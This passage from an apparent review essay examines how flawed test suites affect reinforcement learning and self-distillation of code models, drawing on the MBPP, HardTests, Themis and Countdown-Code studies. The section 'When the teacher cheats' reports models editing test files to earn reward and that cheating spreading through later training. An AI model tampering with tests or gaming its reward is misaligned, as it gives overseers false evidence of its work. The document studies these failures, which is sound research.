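During training, the runs on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the runs on the extra tests, but they showed no advantage on unseen tasks. Someone comparing only the two reward curves would have wrongly concluded that the original tests produced a better model.

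About 15% of the programs that earned a reward under the original tests failed the extra tests. (Zhang also reports 8.82%, once as a share of rewarded rollouts and once as a share of all rollouts. Only the second fits the other numbers.) But the extra tests contain mistakes too, so a program that fails them may still be correct.

Zhang therefore examined such programs from the main model's runs. The audit covered all 2,821 of them because two earlier attempts to label a small sample had failed their own quality checks. Each exercise had written rules, and a human approved each ruling. A program counted as truly wrong only if none of four other causes explained the failure: an extra test that rejects correct code, an input the exercise does not allow, a mismatch over some convention, or a time or memory limit.

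By this standard, 47.57% of the programs were truly wrong. Most of them came from a limited number of exercises, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The same audit gave 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for Llama, though Zhang checked Llama's programs less thoroughly.

The two shares combined imply that roughly 7% of rewards in the main runs went to programs that were actually wrong. The original MBPP tests therefore had a precision of about 93% on this policy, much better than their reputation as a weak suite suggests.

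The errors were also predictable. In one round of sampling before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per exercise and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 exercises, this "leakiness" score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of bad rewards during training, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.79), and the correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

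On the 77 training exercises that the score flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Fixing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the accepted failures, although some of those fixes would be to the extra tests.

An average over all tasks could hide worse performance on tasks with weak tests. Zhang looked for this after seeing the results, so the evidence is only exploratory. On 47 unseen exercises with leaky tests, the main model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, and all five pairs of runs showed a gap in that direction. But five exercises accounted for 60% of the gap, and the DeepSeek model showed a gap of 1.39 points in the opposite direction. Training on the original tests may hurt performance on such exercises, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

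### Were the errors learned or already there?

The models had many chances to learn wrong programs from GRPO. In about 12% of the main model's groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, yet they received all of the positive advantage. If the policy were learning to exploit the original tests, programs that passed only those tests should have received a growing share of the rewards.

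The share rose from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. The exercise that produced the most truly wrong programs had 55 of them, all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Zhang also searched for typical signs of cheating, such as code written to recognize the tests, and found none.

In the most informative check, Zhang picked 11 cases in which a particular wrong output kept earning reward and had the untrained models attempt those exercises again. Among their programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the same wrong output was at least as common as after training in 9 of the 11 cases. The tests rewarded these mistakes, but the models were already making them before training, so training does not seem to have created them.

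The share of wrong programs among those accepted can stay steady even if training reinforces them. GRPO does not distinguish between correct and wrong accepted programs, so if it makes them all more likely at about the same rate, the share of wrong ones stays the same. Zhang's evidence therefore counts against the model specializing in errors, but some errors could still become more frequent along with the correct solutions.

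Zhang also preregistered a test of whether 400 steps are too few for exploitation to develop, using new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, three per suite. The main measure was the share of groups in which the only programs that passed were wrong according to the extra tests. This share changed by less than 0.01 points per 100 steps in both models, while the rate of correct solutions kept rising.

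The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, since the experiment would probably have detected growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weak, because the experiment would have missed even a four-point rise over the whole run 63% of the time. The longer runs reused the same 250 exercises, so they don't show what would happen with new or harder ones.

### More comparisons on contest problems

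In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model as He and colleagues and also compared new tests with TACO's. To build the new tests, they used programs to generate ordinary and extreme inputs, and kept an input only if two known-correct solutions gave the same output. Both training runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and lasted 65 steps with 16 tests per problem. The scores are pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

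| Qwen3-4B | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.7% | 66.9% | 21.5% | 54.1% |
| TACO tests | 98.5% | 69.7% | 26.0% | 57.3% |
| Klear-CodeTest tests | 98.6% | 72.3% | 27.5% | 59.1% |

Training on the new tests beat training on TACO's by 1.8 points, close to the 2.5-point gap in the HardTests experiment. But here training on TACO's tests improved on the untrained model by 3.2 points, whereas in the HardTests experiment it appeared to make the model slightly worse. This makes it more likely that the earlier decline was noise or was caused by the training setup.

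However, the two runs may not have used the same problems. Fu and colleagues measured how often the model passed each problem under each test suite, dropped the problems it never passed, and kept 3,000 for each run. If a faulty test in one suite rejected every solution, that problem would drop out of that suite's set but could stay in the other. This filter removes some of the worst tests before training, so the experiment may understate the effect of bad tests in an unfiltered dataset.

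Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, were concerned with two kinds of undeserved reward: wrong programs that pass and "slow positives", programs with the right logic that are too inefficient. Their system has a language model write code that generates test inputs and code that checks them against the problem's rules. They trained four 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO, once on TACO's original tests and once on the new ones. These are their LiveCodeBench pass@1 scores:

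| Starting model | Untrained | TACO tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

The gaps between the two suites are small, from 0.6 to 1.4 points, but training on the Themis tests gave the higher score all four times. That would happen by chance alone once in 16 tries. Training on the Themis tests also gave higher scores on HumanEval and MBPP for all four models, but those scores come from the same training runs, so they add less independent evidence than they seem to. The system could not produce valid tests for some problems, which were dropped, so the two training sets may differ slightly.

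TACO's tests delivered most of the benefit. On average they raised the LiveCodeBench score by 5.7 points, and the better tests added about one more. (The paper's summary table makes the difference look larger for Qwen2.5-7B, because it gives an average of 56.7 where the individual scores work out to 53.9. With the correction, the better tests add 1.2 points to that average instead of 4.0.)

Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a collection of synthetic problems with synthetic tests. On a random sample of 10,000 problems, rewards quickly climbed to nearly 1, which left the model little to learn from. Its LiveCodeBench score barely improved, from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and then adding Themis tests raised it to 19.4%. Ye and colleagues attribute the stalled training to false positives,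 but easy problems would also saturate the rewards. The gain from adding Themis tests is the best evidence that the tests themselves mattered, since the selection of problems apparently stayed the same.

Both Ye et al. and He et al. built on *Code-R1*, an open training project that Liu and Zhang released in 2025. It uses about 2,000 LeetCode problems with generally reliable tests and 10,000 problems filtered from TACO's 26,000. In the project's documentation, Liu and Zhang advise developers to check both the data and the sandbox before training, because wrong tests, unsolvable problem statements and mismatched software can produce false rewards that interfere with the model's learning. Their advice is based on encountering these faults, not on measuring how much the filtering improved the trained model.

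### Larger models

Two teams have run comparisons on models with 32 billion parameters. In *CodeContests+*, researchers at ByteDance and Peking University fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO on either the original CodeContests tests or their rebuilt ones. Using the rebuilt tests instead of the originals raised the LiveCodeBench score, averaged over 15 answers per problem, from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

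Averaging over 15 answers reduces noise in evaluation but not in training, and the team reports no repeated runs. It is also unclear whether both runs used the same problems. The team states in one passage that they did, but in another describes training on a high-quality subset of the new collection and on "the original CodeContests".

The difference matters because the original tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs on more than 4,000 problems. A policy can learn almost nothing from such a problem, even when its solutions are good. If those problems were in one run but not the other, some of the improvement could come from having more usable problems.

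The most recent comparison is from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (this Zhang is not the author of the MBPP study). Their method, RobustTests, uses a language model to write almost correct programs and then write tests to break them. It keeps a varied selection of the tests that expose a fault. The team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on the same set of about 3,300 problems in each run, with about 40 tests per problem.

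| Tests used for training | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75% |
| HardTests method, rebuilt by the team | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% |

With the usual pass-or-fail reward, training on RobustTests produced a score 2.4 points higher than training on CodeContests+. The paper's headline gain of 3 points also includes the effect of giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, which raised the score to 68.39%. The comparison omits the untrained model's score, so we can't tell whether RobustTests accounts for a small part of the total gain from training or nearly all of it.

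The other four rows fit poorly with the view that more accurate tests reliably train better models. He and colleagues found that, on hard problems, tests written directly by a language model are far less precise than those from their full method, HardTests. Here, however, the model trained with the direct tests scored half a point higher than the one trained with HardTests. That gap could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues used their own version of each method and corrected the direct tests with a reference solution. Even so, a large advantage for the HardTests method should have shown up.

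Zhang and colleagues inspected the winning suite by hand and found that even there, about 10% of the tests that had passed their filter were invalid. Its advantage may therefore come from catching more wrong programs, even if it also rejects some correct ones. The team also had reason to want its own method to win, as did the other four teams that introduced a test suite.

### Why the results differ

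The table below gives each team's gap in favor of the tests it considered better. For Zhang and colleagues, it compares RobustTests with CodeContests+.

| Study | Model size | Gap in points | Same problems in both runs | Runs reported per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, MBPP | 1.5B | 0.2 | Yes | 5 |
| He and colleagues | 4B | 2.5 | Yes | 1 |
| Fu and colleagues | 4B | 1.8 | Selected separately | 1 |
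| Ye and colleagues | 7B, four models | 0.6 to 1.4 | Nearly | 1 per model |
| *CodeContests+* | 32B | 0.7 to 2.6, by difficulty | Unclear | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32B | 2.4 | Yes | 1 |

The MBPP result differs from the others less than the raw points suggest. Its models gained only about two points from training in total, so bad tests could not have reduced the gain by many points. Better tests accounted for 1.8 points of a 5-point gain (36%) in the Klear-CodeTest experiment and about 15% of the gain in the Themis experiment. For MBPP, Zhang's best estimate is about 10%, with an upper bound of 0.75 points, or roughly 37%. The MBPP data could therefore contain an effect as large, relative to the total gain, as in either contest experiment without Zhang having been able to detect it.

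The confidence intervals from Zhang's repeated runs also imply that the gap measured from a single pair of runs would typically differ from the true gap by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points by chance. If other setups are about as noisy, none of the four Themis gaps is strong evidence on its own. Gaps of around two points are harder to attribute to chance, but HardTests' 105 problems probably give noisier results than Zhang's 292 tasks.

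The most convincing explanation for the small MBPP gap is that the two MBPP suites differed less in accuracy than the contest suites did. Only about 7% of the rewards from the original MBPP tests went to truly wrong programs, and the extra tests replaced some of those errors with false negatives. In the earlier measurements on a 7B model's programs, precision averaged over the difficulty levels was 61% for TACO and 79% for HardTests. The explanation is hard to confirm because none of the contest studies measured how precise its suites were on the policy it was training. The HardTests method's weak results at 32B also suggest that precision measured on another model's programs is a poor guide to how useful a suite will be in training.

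Better tests helped most on problems of medium difficulty in five of the six comparisons that give a breakdown. In the sixth, Themis with Qwen2.5-7B, hard problems gained slightly more. The pattern makes sense, because even weak tests mostly reward correct programs on easy problems, while on the hardest ones so few programs pass strict tests that there is almost nothing to reinforce. But these breakdowns group the evaluation problems by difficulty, and no team varied the difficulty of the training problems while holding everything else fixed. The MBPP exercises were not trivial for Zhang's models, since only about half of the rollouts in the main runs passed the extra tests, and little more than a third did in the two smaller models.

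On contest problems, a suite with only small inputs rewards slow programs that LiveCodeBench will reject. MBPP exercises are short functions that rarely need a fast algorithm, and Zhang's audit did not count programs that timed out as truly wrong. If weak tests do the most harm by letting slow programs pass, the MBPP study could not have detected it. That possibility fits He and colleagues' finding that slow programs make up a large share of the failing programs that models write. The 32B results are evidence against it, because tests that a model writes directly tend to have small inputs, yet Qwen3-32B did as well when trained on them as when trained on tests from the HardTests method. None of the six teams trained on the same suite with and without its large inputs, which would settle the question.

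**Model size.** The gap is larger at 4B than at 7B, and the two 32B studies resemble the 4B ones, so it does not grow steadily with size. The 4B models were also newer and wrote long chains of reasoning, so size is not the only difference in the comparison. Zhang found one reason to be careful about extending the small-model result to stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read accepted programs from the two smaller replication models without running them. Given one correct and one truly wrong program, they scored the correct one higher about 96% and 89% of the time, respectively. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged programs it had written itself, the figure was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The two sets of programs were different, so these figures are not directly comparable. Still, if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, weak tests may also miss more of them.

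Zhang's MBPP runs had more steps than most, at 400 compared with 65 for Klear-CodeTest and at most 100 for HardTests, but far fewer rollouts. Zhang's published totals work out to about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 16 per step, and the 800-step runs only doubled that. HardTests lists a batch size of 32 with 32 samples each, which would be about 100,000 rollouts in 100 steps if the batch size refers to the number of problems. The Klear-CodeTest settings imply about 130,000. In the Klear-CodeTest experiment, the advantage of the better tests lasted through the later part of training, which is at least consistent with small differences in reward needing many rollouts to show up.

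Zhang compared the models at step 400, which was fixed in advance, while He and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation reward. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints tends to make both models look better. It would favor HardTests if each run used its own tests for validation, because the less accurate TACO tests would identify the best TACO checkpoint less reliably. Part of the 2.5-point gap could then come from better checkpoint selection rather than better training. Scoring every saved checkpoint from both runs with the same independent tests would separate these effects.

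## Why did test quality seem to matter less when learning from a teacher?

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions can skip the tests. The first version of the HardTests paper, from May 2025, compared fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 46,600 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 with fine-tuning it on only the 13,000 that passed the HardTests suite. The model trained on all the solutions reached 32.86% pass@1, and the model trained on only the passing ones reached 25.24%.

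Discarding the failed solutions therefore lowered the score by 7.6 points, about three times the gain from using the same tests instead of TACO's in reinforcement learning. The filter changed much more than the share of correct solutions, so the experiment can't support the conclusion that a teacher's mistakes are harmless and that good tests matter only when a model learns from its own work.

### What else the filter removed

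The filter removed 72% of the data, so the filtered run had fewer solutions to learn from and also much less training. Both runs apparently made ten passes through their data in batches of 128, which works out to about 3,600 updates for the unfiltered run and 1,000 for the filtered one.

The model trained on filtered solutions probably saw easier problems too. R1 fails most often on hard problems, so even a perfectly accurate filter that keeps only passing solutions would remove most of the hard ones.

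He and colleagues also used only one test suite here. They compared filtering with not filtering, so we can't tell from the result whether an accurate filter works better than a less accurate one. A more lenient suite might even have produced a better student by letting through more solutions to hard problems.

The later version of the paper leaves this experiment out of its main text, which covers only self-distillation and reinforcement learning. Its appendix still lists the training settings for teacher distillation, but not the scores.

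### Training a model on its own solutions

The self-distillation experiment is better controlled because its three training sets cover the same problems and have the same number of examples. He and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and kept the 4,989 problems on which at least one solution passed the HardTests suite and at least one failed. For each problem, they put a passing solution in the first set, a failing one in the second, and one picked at random in the third. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each set and tested it on the 105 LiveCodeBench problems from their reinforcement learning experiment.

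| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Failing solutions | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Random solutions | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passing solutions | 36.00% | 60.00% |

The paper concludes that self-distillation is "highly dependent on sample quality and needs a good verifier". Training on passing solutions gave better results than training on failing ones at both values of *k*. But training on any of the three sets lowered pass@1, so a developer who cared about first attempts would have done best to skip it.

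The random set also casts doubt on that conclusion. Between one and four of the five solutions to each problem passed, so a random pick was correct between 20% and 80% of the time. If pass@1 rose in proportion to the share of correct solutions, the random set should have scored between 34.4% and 35.6%. It scored 1.7 to 2.9 points lower than expected. The all-passing and all-failing sets scored 2.0 points apart, so something other than correctness, most likely chance, moved the scores by about as much as correctness did. The paper reports no repeated runs.

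On pass@10, the three sets do rank in the expected order, and the model trained on passing solutions solved four more of the 105 problems than the original model did. I think the experiment is weak evidence that correct solutions are better training data than wrong ones. We can learn little from it about how good the verifier must be, because the two extremes differ far more in precision than any two real test suites would.

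### Failed solutions from a strong teacher

One explanation is that a teacher's failed attempt still contains something new to the student, while a model's own failed attempt contains only what the model already does. R1 writes out long reasoning before each program, and a student can learn from it how to break a problem down or check a special case even if the final program is wrong.

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the first half of this at Nvidia in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on R1's solutions to CodeContests problems, sorted by whether they passed that dataset's own tests. The passing and failing sets were the same size.

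| R1 solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
| Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
| Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

Filtering lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points, close to the 7.6-point drop in the HardTests experiment. Dataset size explains little of the 7.1-point drop, because training on the equally small set of failing solutions lowered the score by only 1.8 points. Size probably mattered more in the HardTests experiment, which used far less data. Ahmad and colleagues saw substantial gains when they grew their own dataset from 25,000 to 100,000 solutions.

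Training on failing solutions beat training on passing ones by 5.3 points, but wrong programs are unlikely to be better teaching material in themselves. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems. On the CodeContests benchmark, the two sets were practically tied. The comparison matches the number of solutions but not the problems, so it can't separate the effects of correctness and problem difficulty.

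Some of the "failing" solutions were probably correct, since the original CodeContests tests reject most correct programs on thousands of problems. Ahmad and colleagues describe the failing set as solutions that fail all tests. Taken literally, that excludes solutions that fail only on a single edge case. It also makes mislabeled solutions more likely, since a correct program can fail on almost every input when the problem's checker is missing.

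Even so, the model that trained only on failing solutions scored slightly higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which got 51.3% on the same benchmark. The model probably learned something from R1's failed attempts. The Nvidia team released its full dataset of 736,712 Python solutions without filtering for correctness, and credited its largest gains to adding more varied and difficult problems.

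*OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project that compared recipes for this kind of data, also tried several ways of filtering a teacher's answers, including unit tests written by a language model. None improved the student significantly.

The same pattern appeared before reasoning models. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes an experiment on questions about dates, in which the teacher sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers read the teacher's explanations and picked out the sound ones. Students trained on every explanation with a right final answer did 5% to 11% better than students trained only on the sound ones. The stricter filter left less data, so this result also mixes the effects of quality and quantity.

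A cleaner test would apply the HardTests self-distillation design to a teacher's solutions. It would take one passing and one failing solution to each problem and put them in separate sets, so that both sets cover the same problems. None of these teacher studies reports such a test for code.

### Self-distillation with the count held fixed

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) provides much better evidence for a model's own solutions. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned it briefly on 300 introductory problems from APPS, and had it write eight solutions to each of 1,500 more. The starting model solved 20.4% of 470 unseen problems. They then built training sets of 1,300 solutions each and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

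Solutions that passed every test raised pass@1 by 5.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.14 to 6.20. Solutions that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points. Solutions that had valid syntax but failed at least one test left pass@1 nearly unchanged (−0.10 points) and lowered pass@8 by 3.16 points.

Here too, failing solutions should come more often from harder problems, but they did not help. On the 173 training problems that all three sets shared, fully passing solutions still beat partly passing ones by 3.3 points. Wrong solutions helped a student when they came from R1 but not when they came from the model itself, as the explanation about new reasoning predicts. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including model size and amount of data (151,251 solutions against 1,300), so the contrast is suggestive at best.

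Zhou and colleagues also varied precision directly by replacing some correct solutions with wrong ones, while keeping the problems and the number of solutions fixed. They used 23 seeds per setting.

| Share of training solutions that pass all tests | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 points |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. If π is the share of correct solutions and Δ(π) the gain, then

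$$\Delta(\pi) \approx \pi \cdot \Delta(1)$$

and every measured value lies within 0.2 points of this line. The line passes through zero, so a set of entirely wrong solutions should produce no gain and no loss, as the syntax-only set roughly did on pass@1. On this measure, the model's own mistakes mostly waste space that correct solutions could have filled.

HardTests was on average 18 points more precise than TACO on a 7B model's programs. At Zhou and colleagues' rate, that difference would be worth roughly 1.3 points of pass@1 in self-distillation. This estimate assumes that the rate carries over to harder problems and that the wrong programs that the tests accept are no worse than the wrong ones in this experiment, and neither assumption is certain.

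The same team ran a second experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote a complete Godot video game from a one-paragraph brief. The strict check accepts a project only if it launches without errors. A lenient check opens the project but ignores many errors. It accepted 887 of the first 888 attempts, and only 73 of those also passed the strict check. After fine-tuning on human-approved example projects, the model produced a launchable game 8.8% of the time on 25 unseen tasks. Adding 67 of its own projects that had passed the strict check raised this to 13.6%, while adding 67 that had passed the lenient check gave 8.6%.

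To test the role of the teacher, the team kept the strict check and the number of projects the same, but took the projects from a later, better version of the model. The launch rate rose to 22.4%. Every project in both sets had passed the same check, so the improvement came from the change in the model that wrote them. Programs that pass the same check can still differ a lot in how instructive they are, and a stronger model may write more instructive ones.

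### Unchecked samples that still help

An experiment at Apple complicates this account. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without running any tests. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench.

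| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Gain on an earlier set of 374 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 0.8 |

The method depends on how the software samples tokens. At temperature *T*, it raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Truncation then discards all but the most likely candidates. The Apple team adjusted both settings when generating the training solutions and again when testing the trained model.

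Their explanation depends on two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value that must follow a comparison sign. At a "fork", several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature prevents errors at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time, while a high temperature adds variety at forks but causes errors at locks. Fine-tuning on truncated samples teaches the model to drop the unlikely tokens at locks while keeping several good options at forks, so it can then use a higher temperature without making as many errors at locks.

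Adjusting the original model's temperature does not have the same effect. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the best setting reached 43.5%, 11.8 points below the fine-tuned model. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the fine-tuned model's advantage was only 1.1 points. The team searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench itself, which may inflate the results somewhat.

In one run, the team set the temperature to 2 and turned truncation off, which made the training data close to gibberish. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, a gain that can hardly have come from correct programs.

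So self-distillation can improve a coding model without a verifier. But the Apple experiments don't include a run using only the samples that passed tests, so they don't show how much a verifier would add. A model could plausibly benefit from both sharpening its token choices and selecting its correct solutions, since these are different mechanisms.

They may also explain why Qwen3-4B got worse in the HardTests experiment, which made 20 passes through its 5,000 solutions. Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained the closely related Qwen3-4B-Thinking for 300 updates of 32 samples, about one pass through their solutions, and it improved by 3.3 points. Heavy repetition may have damaged the HardTests models regardless of which solutions they were trained on, though the sampling settings also differed between the two experiments.

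*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) partly disagrees with the Apple result. It reports that training on a model's own raw output can hurt performance, and that filtering helps in several domains. The model does the filtering itself, by sampling several candidate solutions and checking them before fine-tuning. Unfiltered self-distillation evidently works under some settings and not others, and the choice of temperature and truncation is a likely reason.

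### Feedback in place of a filter

A newer family of methods uses the verifier's output to turn the model into its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) introduced one of these, SDPO. The model first attempts a problem. A second copy then receives the problem together with extra information, such as a verified solution, and scores the same attempt token by token. Training moves the predictions the model makes without this information toward those of the better-informed copy.

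*DemoPSD* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes, here slightly simplified:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *ŷ* the model's attempt, *y*\* the extra information and *t* the position in the attempt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Training holds the informed copy fixed during each update so that it does not drift toward the uninformed model and ignore *y*\*.

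Unlike GRPO, SDPO can single out the token where the attempt went wrong. But it still depends on whether *y*\*, the solution shown to the informed copy, is correct. If the tests had wrongly accepted *y*\*, the copy could push the model toward the same mistake at many separate tokens.

Written comments on the attempt can also serve as the extra information. In *MulFeRL* (2026), which compared its method with SDPO, GPT-4o supplied the comments. Part of the signal then comes from another model, so learning from oneself becomes hard to distinguish from learning from a teacher.

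### When the teacher cheats

In the teacher experiments so far, R1's wrong solutions were genuine attempts to solve the problem. A teacher can also pass the tests by tampering with them, and a student might copy the tampering.

Khalifa and colleagues built *Countdown-Code* (2026) to study this. The model has to write a program that solves an arithmetic puzzle, but it can also edit the file that contains the tests. The training reward comes from running the program against the model's version of the test file. A second, hidden score uses the original file, so any gap between the two scores reveals cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on another model's solutions, some of which cheated, and then trained them further with GRPO.

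Gupta and Joshi found that training on the contaminated solutions could lead models that had not cheated at first to do so during later reinforcement learning. Two of the six models trained on such solutions went on to cheat, compared with two of eight trained by reinforcement learning alone. Those numbers are too small to show that contaminated data makes models more likely to cheat. But true performance collapsed in the fine-tuned models that cheated, whereas in the others it only stopped improving. At its peak, cheating appeared in 80% to 90% of rollouts.

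Khalifa and colleagues also checked whether the resistant models had seen too few examples of cheating. They varied the share of contaminated solutions but kept the total number fixed, so differences in the amount of training data could not explain the results, as they might in the HardTests teacher experiment.

Clean demonstrations do not seem to carry the same risk. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task and found little cheating in models fine-tuned on human solutions, although those models also barely improved at the puzzles.

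Filtering a teacher's solutions with the tests doesn't remove those that tamper with the tests, because they pass. It can even make them a larger share of the data. If 28 of every 100 teacher solutions pass, about the share in the HardTests experiment, and one of those 28 cheats, then cheating solutions make up 1% of the unfiltered data and about 3.6% of the filtered data. To remove them, a developer has to run each program against a copy of the tests that the teacher could not edit.

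## How much error can reinforcement learning absorb?

A policy can learn to tamper with the tests because tampering works every time. Other verifier errors are closer to random. For example, a correct program may miss its time limit and lose its reward because the machine is busy, but it would probably pass on another run. The simplest theory treats all verifier errors as random, with a probability that depends only on whether the program is correct.

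### The signal that survives

Let *r*\* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, *F* the false-positive rate and *N* the false-negative rate. A correct program earns an average reward of 1 − *N*, and a wrong one earns *F*. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = F + (1 - F - N)\,r^* = F + J\,r^*$$

*J* is Youden's index, the average reward of correct programs minus the average reward of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong programs more often than correct ones.

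If a share *p* of the policy's programs is correct, the average reward in a group is *F* + *Jp*. Subtracting this average from a program's expected reward leaves *J*(*r*\* − *p*). The false-positive rate *F* cancels because it adds the same amount to every rollout's expected reward, so the errors only multiply the signal by *J*.

The earlier example suite had a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so its *J* is 0.75. If a quarter of the programs are correct, a correct program's reward is on average 0.5625 above the group mean and a wrong program's is 0.1875 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the suite's errors reduce both to three quarters of their full size.

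GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the average GRPO update shrinks by

$$J \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where the two σs are the standard deviations of the rewards without and with errors. For the example suite, the factor is about 0.69 when a quarter of the programs are correct, but only 0.28 when 2% are. GRPO normally reinforces rare successes very strongly. On a hard problem, false positives make passing common, and most of that extra weight disappears.

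### Slower learning or a different result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors only slow training or also change where it ends up. They model each problem as a choice among a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and GRPO shifts probability toward approaches with above-average rewards. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong approach, the share of correct programs changes over time as

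$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction:

- If *J* is above zero, the share of correct programs rises toward 100%, however noisy the verifier.
- If *J* is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average.
- If *J* is below zero, wrong programs take over.

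According to this model, any verifier with a positive *J* eventually produces the same policy as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This estimate is roughly right when the policy solves half its attempts, but their equation implies a longer delay on hard problems. If *J* is 0.5, false positive and false negative rates are equal, and 5% of programs are correct, learning is about a quarter as fast as with a perfect verifier.

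For the contest suites measured earlier, *J* is between 0.57 and 0.82, well above zero. This is the share of correct programs they accept minus the share of wrong programs they accept, measured mostly on human submissions. However, the equation applies to each problem separately, and a suite with a high average *J* can still have a low *J* on some problems. On the thousands of problems where the original CodeContests tests reject at least 90% of correct programs, *J* cannot exceed 0.1.

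A test suite that is missing some tests but has no faulty ones still accepts every correct program, so its *J* cannot fall below zero. If a test's stored answer is wrong, however, only programs that share the mistake can pass, so *J* is negative on that problem.

The model also assumes small training steps on fresh rollouts, no randomness from small groups, a policy that writes a correct program at least occasionally, and no transfer between training problems. Its least realistic assumption is that the verifier errs at random. A real test suite usually gives the same program the same verdict every time, so a wrong program that passes earns exactly as much reward as a correct one, and training does not eliminate it.

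This may explain why Zhang's MBPP experiment only partly fits the theory. Zhang places the original MBPP tests well above *J* = 0, where the theory predicts that wrong programs will die out. Wrong programs did not spread, but the share of false positives fell measurably in only one of the three model families.

### Flipping verdicts on purpose

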